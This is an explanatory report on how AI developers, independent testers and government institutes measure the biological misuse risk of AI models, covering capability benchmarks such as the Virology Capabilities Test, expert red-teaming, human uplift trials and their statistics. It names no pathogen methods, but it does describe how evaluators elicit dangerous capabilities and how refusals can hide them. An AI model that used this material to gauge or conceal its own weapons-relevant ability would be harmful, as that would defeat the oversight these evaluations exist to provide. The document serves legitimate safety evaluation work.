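# Agreeing how to measure catastrophic biological risk from AI, and the part governments play

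## Biological misuse of AI and the bodies that test for it

Biological misuse of AI means using an AI model to help cause harm with a disease-causing organism or a toxin. Most of the concern is about general-purpose models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, which answer questions on almost any subject, write code and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. More specialised models are trained on biological data and help scientists design proteins and other molecules.

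The companies that build the leading general-purpose models now test them for dangerous capabilities before release. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to large-scale harm, even if no one ever uses it that way. Some governments and a few independent research groups test the same models. These structured tests are usually called evaluations. Developers, governments and researchers only partly agree on which evaluations to run, how to run them, and what result should lead to action.

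### Why biology became a leading concern

Causing serious harm with biology has generally required training. Much of what a trained biologist knows is not written down in a form that beginners could follow, and beginners who get stuck usually have nobody to ask. A general-purpose model might change both, because it can gather scattered information, explain it at the user's level, and suggest why a procedure failed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, concludes that models can already supply some "tacit knowledge", the practical expertise that people normally pick up only by working in a laboratory.

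If that is right, it undercuts an assumption in much older policy that only a small number of well-resourced institutions can do the most consequential work. Several participants pointed out that existing ways of managing the risk rest on this assumption when the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, brought together more than 50 people from universities, industry and government in June 2025 to discuss AI and biological risk. The federation's write-up, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), separates the worry that general-purpose models lower the barrier for people with little skill from the worry that specialised design tools raise the ceiling on what experts can attempt. These call for different tests, since a study of beginners will reveal very little about what a model adds to a professional's work.

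The other reason to measure the risk is its potential scale. Unlike an explosion or a chemical release, a contagious disease can spread far beyond the people it first infects, so even people who think an attack unlikely may consider the risk worth measuring. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. In it, 70% said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Their top concern was biology capable of starting a pandemic, ahead of chemical attacks. The survey records what informed people fear, which helps explain why governments are paying attention, but it does not measure what any model can do.

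However, a would-be attacker needs more than information, and some experts think the other requirements (equipment, controlled materials, the skill to carry out complex procedures) will continue to stop most novices. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, there is still substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises the overall risk, and researchers disagree about whether it mainly helps novices or makes existing experts more efficient. A model that answers hard questions well is alarming if lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, but it might change very little if the main obstacles are hands-on work and supplies. The Federation of American Scientists warns against overconfidence in both directions, because impressive answers may not translate into real ability and today's bottlenecks may not last.

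Much of the biological knowledge that could help an attacker also helps people develop vaccines and drugs, so developers cannot remove it from their models without making them less useful for that work. This overlap, called "dual use", also makes it hard to judge a user's intent. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed that it had disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. According to Bettelheim and Owens, the company did not treat the cases as a sign that an AI-assisted biological threat was imminent, and it noted that harmful research is difficult to distinguish from legitimate research.

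### Two meanings of "emergent"

People who work on these risks often describe them as emergent or emerging, and they use the word in two ways.

In the first sense, an emergent risk is one that is only now appearing. Bengio and colleagues limit their review to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. Researchers can study plenty of documented harms for some of these risks, such as AI-generated scams, but for biology they have to rely much more on laboratory studies, modelling and expert judgement.

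Testers normally check a risk score against outcomes. A hospital that scores patients by their risk of a heart attack, for example, can wait and see which of them have one. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks, and testing is meant to help prevent them. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in measures that do not work if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

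In the second sense, an emergent capability is one that arises in training without anyone having aimed at it. Developers do not build a language model by writing a list of skills and programming each one. They first train it to predict text, on an enormous quantity of it, and then refine it with further training. Along the way the model becomes able to do many things that no one specifically set out to teach, and its makers find out what those are largely by trying it. (Biology is a mixed case. Developers do want their models to be good at it, for the sake of medicine and research, so some of the ability is deliberate even where the harmful application of it is not.)

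Testers have to decide what to look for before they know what a model can do. They can also miss an ability if they ask in the wrong way or give up too soon. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and two teams that put different amounts of effort into it can reach different conclusions about the same model.

Test results can also be wrong in either direction. In its 2023 plans for testing, the British government described a gap in which evaluators underestimate what a system can do. Bengio and colleagues describe a broader "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, and often seem to overstate its usefulness. A result could be too low because the testers did not try hard enough, or too high because the test was easier than the real task, and nobody can tell which from the score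 alone.

Delay makes these problems worse. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models created in 2022. AI changes so much in three years that a careful study can be sound about the model it examined and still be a poor guide to the models people are using when they read it.

### Who does the testing

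Most of the testing happens inside the companies that build the models. Many of them have published a safety framework, which sets out how the company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Many of these frameworks center on thresholds, levels of capability at which the company says it will take a further step, such as adding stronger safeguards. OpenAI labels some models "High capability" under its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic has numbered AI Safety Levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels in its Frontier Safety Framework.

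All three companies put these documents to use in 2025. OpenAI applied its "High" safeguards for the first time, to ChatGPT Agent and a version of GPT-5, as a precaution and without definitive evidence that the models had reached the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level because, although its tests had not shown that the model crossed the threshold, the company could not rule out that further testing would. At Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk, and the company added mitigations. OpenAI and Anthropic acted because their tests could not establish whether the models had crossed the threshold. That is a defensible way to use a weak measurement, but it left each company to decide for itself how much doubt was acceptable.

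Frameworks differ a good deal in what they commit a company to and how much they disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades them against a list of criteria. It gives one company 75% for stating publicly which risks its framework covers and 10% for explaining its governance structure, which would include who at the company is responsible for what.

Outside evaluators are a second group. SecureBio, an American non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, designs tests of what AI models can do in biology. RAND, a much older research organisation that has long worked for the US government, has run its own studies and also works on the methods behind them. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a RAND report by Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), draws on interviews with 16 people who run studies of how AI affects human performance, and describes the methodological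 problems they encountered. Groups like these have no product to sell and can bring specialist knowledge that a software company may lack. But they usually need a developer's cooperation to examine a model before its release, and they have no authority over what the developer does with the findings.

The third group is national institutes, which governments set up to test advanced AI and develop the science of testing it. The first was Britain's, which grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce that the government had launched earlier in 2023. Ministers presented it to Parliament that November, the same month Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The institute was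 to run evaluations, carry out research and help companies, governments and academics share information.

The government's reasons for wanting such a body are still the main arguments for having one. Developers did their own safety research, but to no common standard of quality or consistency. Most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies, and outsiders could not verify the results. The government also argued that only a state could run the tests that touched on national security, because they require access to very sensitive knowledge. Biological science was among the early priorities.

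Ministers also said explicitly that the institute would not be a regulator, would not declare any system "safe", and would take no responsibility for decisions about whether to release one. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute.

The US government announced the US AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It placed the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that deals with measurement and technical standards. According to an online wiki entry, *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute had an initial budget of $10 million, and more than 280 organisations had joined its consortium by December 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

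The second change came with an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order covers federal documents and communications, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). By 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Readers can take "SI" in its recent publications to mean AI.

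The US centre's remit is narrower than its latest name might suggest. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial systems. Like its British counterpart, it was set up to test and advise. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also helps to write guidelines and voluntary standards.

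### Three kinds of test

These bodies mostly use three kinds of test. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which testers give to a model without involving human participants. In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length, as a determined attacker might, and judge how much dangerous help they could get from it. A human uplift study compares how well people do at a task with and without an AI model, usually by assigning them at random to one group or the other.

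Guidance on how to do this testing well is still being written. NIST opened a draft guide to benchmarks for public comment until the end of March 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". A companion draft on uplift studies followed on 24 November, with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Developers are not required to follow either draft.

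In the meantime, developers and governments have to make decisions with the tests they have. In most cases the developer sets the threshold, runs the test, and judges whether the result crosses it. A few jurisdictions have begun to make some of these practices legal requirements, and there are growing calls in the United States for the government to review powerful models itself, replacing the current voluntary consultations. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that such reviews are taking place. But a government reviewer would face the same uncertain tests as the companies, and would need some basis for trusting one result over another.

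## Capability, uplift and risk

Two testers can disagree about a model because one measured what it can do and the other measured how much it helps the people who use it. Researchers call the first capability and the second uplift. Neither is a measure of risk, which is how likely anyone is to come to harm. Writing about AI and biology often mixes up the three, sometimes within a single definition. For example, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) defines "capability uplift" as an ability of AI systems, although most researchers use "uplift" for a change in what people can do.

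### Keeping the three apart

Capability is what a model can do, and testers can measure it without involving any users. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have (the baseline). Risk is broader, because it also depends on whether anyone intends harm, whether they can get the materials, how well the model's safeguards hold, and what defences would stop an attempt or limit the damage.

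Suppose a model scores 95% on a written exam for piano tuners. A researcher then asks beginners to tune a piano in an afternoon, giving half of them the model and the other half an ordinary internet connection. Both groups might do about equally badly. The model adds little because beginners can already find decent instructions online, and most of the difficulty lies in hearing when two strings are in tune and turning the pin very slightly. Some beginners will also fail to ask the model the right question, or will ignore a correct answer. The uplift would then be close to zero, even though the exam score was accurate. But a much weaker model could produce a lot of uplift if it supplied the one thing beginners were missing.

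*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for human uplift studies, states more generally that a high benchmark score does not imply that users will do better on real tasks.

Estimating risk from uplift requires figures that cannot be obtained by testing a model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) writes risk as N × P × H, where N is the number of attacks attempted in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H is the expected harm from a success. AI most immediately affects P, which uplift studies try to estimate, but it can also affect N. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, pointed out that if AI makes a laboratory feat look more achievable, more people may attempt it. That would raise N even if the model made none of them any better at it.

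*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, attempts to go all the way from test results to an estimate of risk. It uses a simple model based on historical cases, expert judgement and the record of comparable events. Such a model is valuable because it makes the assumptions explicit, but attacks have been too rare for anyone to know N or H with much confidence.

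There is also some disagreement about whether evaluations should consider the user's intent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes uplift studies as measuring how much a model increases "a would-be attacker's capabilities". Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, argue that testers should look for anything that makes large-scale harm meaningfully more likely, whatever the user intends, because laboratory accidents, which a study built around attackers would leave out, can also threaten the public.

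### Difference and ratio

The simplest definition of uplift is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate at baseline

Uplift can also be expressed as a ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate at baseline. Suppose 200 beginners try to tune a piano, 100 with only the internet and 100 with an AI model as well. Six people succeed in the internet group and nine in the AI group. The difference between the success rates is 3 percentage points, and the ratio is 1.5. "AI makes beginners 50% more likely to succeed" and "AI helps 3 beginners in 100" are both fair descriptions of that result, but they leave very different impressions.

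Neither description is reliable, though, because the groups are small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from about −4 to +10 points. The model might have made the beginners slightly worse, or it might have more than doubled their success rate. The interval for the ratio is also wide, from about 0.55 to 4.

The researcher would need about 1,200 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points (80% power). Few teams can recruit 2,400 beginners for a piano trial, let alone a laboratory trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, found a median of 110 participants across the studies they discussed with practitioners. A trial of ordinary size may therefore find no significant uplift even when there is some.

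The two measures can also rank the same results in opposite orders, as a few more invented figures show:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9% | 3 points | 1.5 |
| 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 5 |
| 0% | 3% | 3 points | undefined |

In the risk formula, the ratio is the factor by which risk grows, and the difference multiplied by N and H is the amount of risk added. This holds only if the success rate is for an entire attack and N and H stay the same. A government would want to know both figures, as well as the baseline rate, which cannot be worked out from the ratio alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biology tasks done at a computer. From that figure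 alone, a reader cannot tell whether accuracy rose from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%.

### What the word leaves open

Even with the formula settled, researchers have to decide whose success to measure, against what, and at which task.

"Novice" covers a wide range of people. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Amazon staff developed with outside specialists. The method requires participants in the biology part of a study to have completed at least one relevant college course but not a degree in the subject. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory.

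The measured uplift could depend on which users are tested. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the replies. Specialists are more likely to gain speed and help with troubleshooting than basic competence. A well-funded state programme might gain least in relative terms, since it can already do so much, but a small improvement there could matter more in absolute terms than a large one for an amateur. Chan and colleagues therefore want researchers to report uplift separately for each kind of user. An average can hide large gains by a few people when most gain nothing, and those few may be the ones who matter for misuse.

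Uplift depends on skill with AI as well as skill in biology. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that someone who has never used a chatbot will probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of practice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, reports that most of the experts its developers interviewed thought participants in safety tests should be trained in AI tools or already familiar with them. Results from untrained participants may better predict a model's effects on the day of release, and results from trained participants its effects a year or two later.

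The baseline is usually internet access without an AI model, though Paskov and colleagues found that some researchers allow only basic search, while others give the comparison group different software or access to human experts. "No AI" is also getting harder to define because many everyday tools now have AI built in.

The baseline could reasonably include existing AI models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes judging a release by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to what existing technology already makes possible. If people can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding one more model will not achieve much. But this baseline rises with every release. Suppose successive models raise beginners' success at piano tuning from 6% to 9%, then to 12%, then to 15%. Each release adds only 3 points over the previous one, but together they add 9. A practitioner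 whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. Keeping a fixed baseline alongside the moving one would guard against it, but only if researchers can still find people who work without AI.

Studies also differ in the task they set. Participants might answer questions, write a plan or do the laboratory work themselves. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on computer-based tasks, whereas *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which novices attempted five hands-on laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Romero-Severson and colleagues reserve the term "real uplift" for practical ability, because someone who can describe an experiment may be unable to carry it out, especially without training. Gupta and colleagues have experts grade written plans, and they distinguish between a model's help in drafting a plan from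 scratch and its help in improving an existing one. Someone who has already done half the work might gain much more or much less from the model than someone starting with nothing.

Hands-on trials come closer to what people worry about, but they are slow and expensive, and biology is hard to measure even in these trials. Experts at the Federation of American Scientists meeting noted that uncertain data, differences between settings and tacit knowledge make a credible baseline hard to set.

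Finally, researchers can test one step of a task or the whole sequence. Restoring an old piano, for example, means diagnosing the faults, finding parts, fitting them and tuning the result. Suppose a beginner's chances at those four stages are 50%, 50%, 10% and 10%, each assuming that the earlier stages went well. The chance of completing all four is 0.25%, or one in 400. If a model made a correct diagnosis certain, a researcher who tested only diagnosis would report an uplift of 50 percentage points, while one who tested the whole restoration would report 0.25 percentage points, though both would find that the model doubled the chance of success.

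*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also breaks an attack into stages and multiplies the chances of success at each one. It warns that simple multiplication gives too low a result when there is more than one way to complete a stage. For a similar reason, a study that finds no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others.

### Uplift as a core safety metric

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that "harmful capability uplift" should become a core measure of AI safety. They use the term to mean how much a leading model increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow.

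Vaccaro and colleagues base their case on gaps in the usual tests. Benchmarks examine a model by itself. When developers do involve people, they mostly ask them to rate the model's answers rather than try to use them. Red-teamers tend to stop once they have drawn out harmful content, without finding out whether anyone could act on it, and they rarely check what the same person could have found with a search engine. Several developers have promised to watch for meaningful help to people who want to cause harm, but the researchers find that these developers measure it in incompatible ways.

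They recommend that every study have at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Most uplift studies leave out the AI-only condition. Including it lets researchers see whether the people contributed anything or just passed on the model's output, and compare capability and uplift on the same task.

They choose the ratio as their main measure. It is easy to explain, and they believe that because it has no units, it allows comparison across tasks and studies that use different scores. If nobody succeeds at baseline and somebody succeeds with AI, the ratio becomes infinite, and they would give that result the closest scrutiny.

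I find the case for measuring uplift stronger than the case for this particular number.

A ratio has no meaning on a scale without a true zero, so ratios can't be used with many quality scores. They are also unreliable for small groups. If none of ten people succeeds at baseline, the true success rate could be as high as one in four, so an infinite ratio may only mean that the group was small. The baseline success rate also limits how large a ratio of success rates can be. Vaccaro and colleagues give 5 as an example of the smallest ratio that would raise a safety concern, but no model could reach it on a task that more than a fifth of people manage unaided.

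They also think that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so they ask for 95% power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* instead calls for a much stricter standard of evidence for new claims, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. In the piano trial, meeting either demand would raise the number of people needed per group from about 1,200 to about 2,000, and meeting both would raise it to about 3,000. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that formal hypothesis tests make sense here, given how much people vary, and would rather record in detail where participants succeed and go wrong. Those records would help explain how a model assists people, but an official deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold will probably still want a number.

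Vaccaro and colleagues suggest saving money by predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and keeping human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. There is little evidence to base these predictions on so far, as only five of the nine published evaluations they list on harmful tasks yield a ratio.

Romero-Severson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that uplift is "not well defined" and so is difficult to measure. They think it becomes clearer within an explicit threat model, which states who might cause harm, with what skills and resources, and by what steps. If the concern is a person working alone with poor equipment, researchers might count how many participants finish a task under those conditions in the time allowed. If the concern is someone who needs a certain quantity of a substance, they would measure how much of a harmless stand-in each participant produced.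 The same AI model could show substantial uplift on one measure and none on the other.

This objection weakens the claim that ratios are comparable across studies, but it is not a reason to reject the proposal. Doubling the score of a written plan is a different finding from doubling the success rate in laboratory work, even though the ratio is 2 in both. Two teams that used the same threat model would make most of the same choices about participants, baseline and task, and could then compare their results.

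### Language models and biological design tools

Many threat models for general-purpose language models assume that the attacker is a novice, which is why some companies' thresholds refer to non-experts. Threat models based on novices are poorly suited to assessing biological design tools, which are more specialised.

As early as 2023, Sandbrink distinguished AI tools that lower barriers for novices from those that raise the ceiling on what experts can do. He added that using both kinds together might let more people reach that higher ceiling, though he described many of these risks as still speculative.

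If researchers gave a protein-design program to beginners, most would probably fail, and the measured uplift would be close to zero. For trained scientists, the natural baseline is older software and methods. Success rate may also be the wrong measure, since the program might save months of work or produce a better design than any earlier method could.

Testers cannot simply reuse their chatbot question sets for biological models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), submitted to the US AI Safety Institute, pointed out that these models do not produce natural language, so tests made of written questions do not work for them. It recommended adapting the performance benchmarks that developers of these tools already use, and starting with capabilities that could lead to pandemic-scale harm. Pannu and colleagues also consider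 "bioweapons planning" too ambiguous to test for and hard to extend beyond language models. Performance benchmarks are practical, but they measure capability, so someone still has to judge what a skilled user would gain.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) contrasts two American assessments. The National Academies concluded that biological design tools could not yet produce pandemic-level pathogens autonomously, while RAND warned that language models were rapidly approaching expert-level performance in biology. Both could be right because they assessed different systems, but people who overlook this difference can think the findings conflict.

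The two kinds of system are becoming harder to separate, however. Developers are adding chat interfaces to biological design software, which lets people without specialist training operate it. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much more accessible this makes the tools, or on whether novices or experts benefit more. General-purpose models have also begun to do design work themselves. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Claude autonomously designed proteins to bind to chosen targets, and laboratory experiments confirmed that they worked. Testing a chatbot with novices and a design tool on benchmarks could therefore miss what a novice can do with both together.

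## What public tests and laboratory trials have found

Most of the public evidence on AI and biological misuse comes from benchmarks, which are cheap to run and easy to repeat on each new model. The British and American institutes used them in joint tests in 2024. On several benchmarks, the leading models now score higher than every specialist who has taken the same test. Studies with human participants are much rarer. When beginners have used AI in a real laboratory, the gains have been modest or very uncertain.

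### Knowledge benchmarks

Several developers report scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a SecureBio benchmark that measures practical knowledge of virology. Its 322 questions focus on working out why an experiment has gone wrong. SecureBio limits the test to methods with both legitimate and harmful uses, and leaves out overtly hazardous material. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. To score a point on a question, a person or model must select every true statement and no false ones.

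The 36 virology experts who took the test averaged 22.1%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026. The average is low partly because of how the test is marked. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question right about one time in 1,000.

All-or-nothing marking also magnifies differences in knowledge, so a model can score more than twice as high as an expert without knowing nearly twice as much. Suppose a question has seven statements, and an expert judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If mistakes on different statements are independent, the expert has a 0.8⁷, or about 21%, chance of getting all seven right. A model that judges each statement correctly 92% of the time has about a 56% chance. The average expert scored roughly 21%, and GPT-6 Astra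 scored roughly 56%.

The comparison also depends on how the experts worked. Zhang and colleagues, a team from SecureBio, the data company Scale AI and two universities, report that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and their colleagues. A virologist with a real problem would often have longer and would probably ask a colleague.

Even so, the models have improved a great deal. In 2025 the leading model outscored 94% of the experts, including on questions in their own specialities. In April 2026 a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, higher than any of the experts. SecureBio, which ran that test, had seen only one other model beat them all, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for OpenAI's next flagship model, released in June. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's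 safety evaluations, puts Claude Mythos Preview at 57.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% when OpenAI tested it and 57.8% when SecureBio did, the highest score SecureBio had recorded.

These scores are all within six points of each other, which could mean that progress in this kind of knowledge has slowed or that the test has little left to measure. In June 2026 SecureBio launched a public dashboard of its results, covering nine companies and more than three years, and reported that leading models had passed its expert baselines and were still improving. GPT-6 Astra only partly fits that trend. It scored 65.9% on SecureBio's companion test about human pathogens, against 66.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 61.6% on a test of very rare specialist knowledge, down from 67.6%.

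OpenAI uses the VCT as one of four tests for its "High" threshold, which covers models that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. It sets an indicative threshold for each test based on how well experts do. The last column below shows the score when OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
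| Errors in published procedures (written answers) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (written answers) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The model passes two of the four tests on its plain scores and three if refusals count as correct. OpenAI reports three, reasoning that a model may be able to answer questions it refuses, so the plain score could understate its ability. It treats the score with every refusal counted as correct as a cautious upper bound. SecureBio instead leaves refused questions out. On the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, the plain score is far below the threshold, but SecureBio's method would give about 86%, which is above it.

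The test the model failed on either count requires written answers about mistakes in well-known procedures. The model also passed a test that requires written answers about procedures nobody has published, so difficulty writing a correct answer, rather than recognising one in a list, can't fully explain the failure. The thresholds for these two tests came from small groups of experts (19 and 12 people), and some of the difference may come from who happened to be in them.

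OpenAI thinks the tacit-knowledge test and the test on unpublished procedures may be close to saturation, where scores are too high to distinguish between models, and is considering retiring both. As a precaution, it treats GPT-6 Astra as "High", but says further laboratory studies may change that conclusion.

OpenAI now uses four other tests to judge whether a model could help experts create new threats. Three rely on unpublished experimental data, so the model has to predict results it could not have looked up. GPT-6 Astra fell short of the threshold on all four. On one of them it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol (0.529). OpenAI describes these thresholds as preliminary and bases them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. The results suggest that a model can be better than virologists at answering troubleshooting questions without being very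 good at predicting the results of new experiments.

Scores from different reports are not always comparable, even when the test has the same name. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the VCT questions that do not need an image. It puts the full test at 279 questions, of which 172 require images, and gives an expert average of 21.1% on the other 107. OpenAI and SecureBio describe a test of 322 questions, so scores on that version should not be compared directly with scores on these 107.

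### Studies of planning and computer-based work

Early uplift studies had people write plans and answers, which is much safer and quicker than laboratory work.

Two such studies appeared in January 2024. In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams play attackers and draw up plans. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. Specialists judged how workable the plans were, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* compared people who had GPT-4 and the internet with people who had only the internet. Half of the 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and half were students. Scores were slightly higher with GPT-4, but the differences were not statistically significant,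 and OpenAI concluded that the model gave "at most a mild uplift".

These results were fairly reassuring at the time because they suggested that language models added little to what a determined person could already find with a search engine. They are now best read as a record of what models could do in early 2024, since GPT-4 is several generations old and neither study could show what its successors would do.

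Developers' own trials have since produced larger effects. Anthropic ran extended trials with novices for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and then for the Claude 4 models. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and say it contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. They also note that earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants.

Anthropic's later virology trial included Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, the control group earned an average of 27% of the available marks, while Mythos Preview working as an agent had the highest average, 68%. Participants who used Mythos Preview still made an average of 4.3 errors that graders considered critical, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Claude Opus 4.6.

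In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a much broader study covering eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. The AI group could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The comparison group could use the internet but not AI.

The headline 4.16-fold gain has a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about a 3.5-fold increase. The 4.16 figure appears to be an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than its probability. If so, at a baseline of 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy of about 12% to 27% with AI. That is a large improvement, but novices with AI still got most of the answers wrong.

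Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts. On the human-pathogen test, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, compared with 31.0% for experts. On the fourth benchmark, a test of molecular biology methods, novices with AI scored 25.3% and experts scored 32.5%.

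On the same test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with AI help. Models working alone also beat assisted novices on most of the benchmarks where the researchers could compare them. The participants evidently did not use the AI well, either because they asked poor questions or overruled good answers. They were also far too confident. When they said they were 100% confident, participants with AI were right about 45% of the time, and those without it were right about 35% of the time.

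AI made no clear difference in one long design exercise, where scores averaged 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. Everyone received the published paper containing the key method. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed most of AI's advantage, because participants no longer had to find the right source, only understand it. If so, much of AI's value to novices may lie in finding information. The evidence for this is weak, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

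The study also had few participants for the number of results it reports. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did the coding tasks, usually one each. Alternating makes good use of a small group because each person serves as their own comparison. But the VCT result is still based on ten people, however many questions they answered.

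### Trials in the laboratory

A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, showed that researchers can measure uplift in a working laboratory, but that doing it well is difficult. Romero-Severson and colleagues published the results in December 2025. They randomly assigned ten employees to two groups of five. One group had the internet and ChatGPT o1, a model from late 2024, and the other had only the internet. Everyone attempted the same three-day exercise, a common one that the researchers chose partly because it was safe.

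On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the exercise, compared with one of the five without it. Even if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in four. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives a figure of three of five for the internet group, who had no AI, but the successes it describes add up to only two.

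Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so neither group's success rate shows what a beginner could manage alone. The researchers concluded that the exercise was too easy for the purpose, since people without AI could mostly get through it. They had not intended the pilot to produce a statistically significant result.

The most useful findings may be the observations of people using the models. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that handled speech and video, the model often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this, but some participants found its answers so long that reading them slowed their work. A benchmark would be unlikely to detect either problem.

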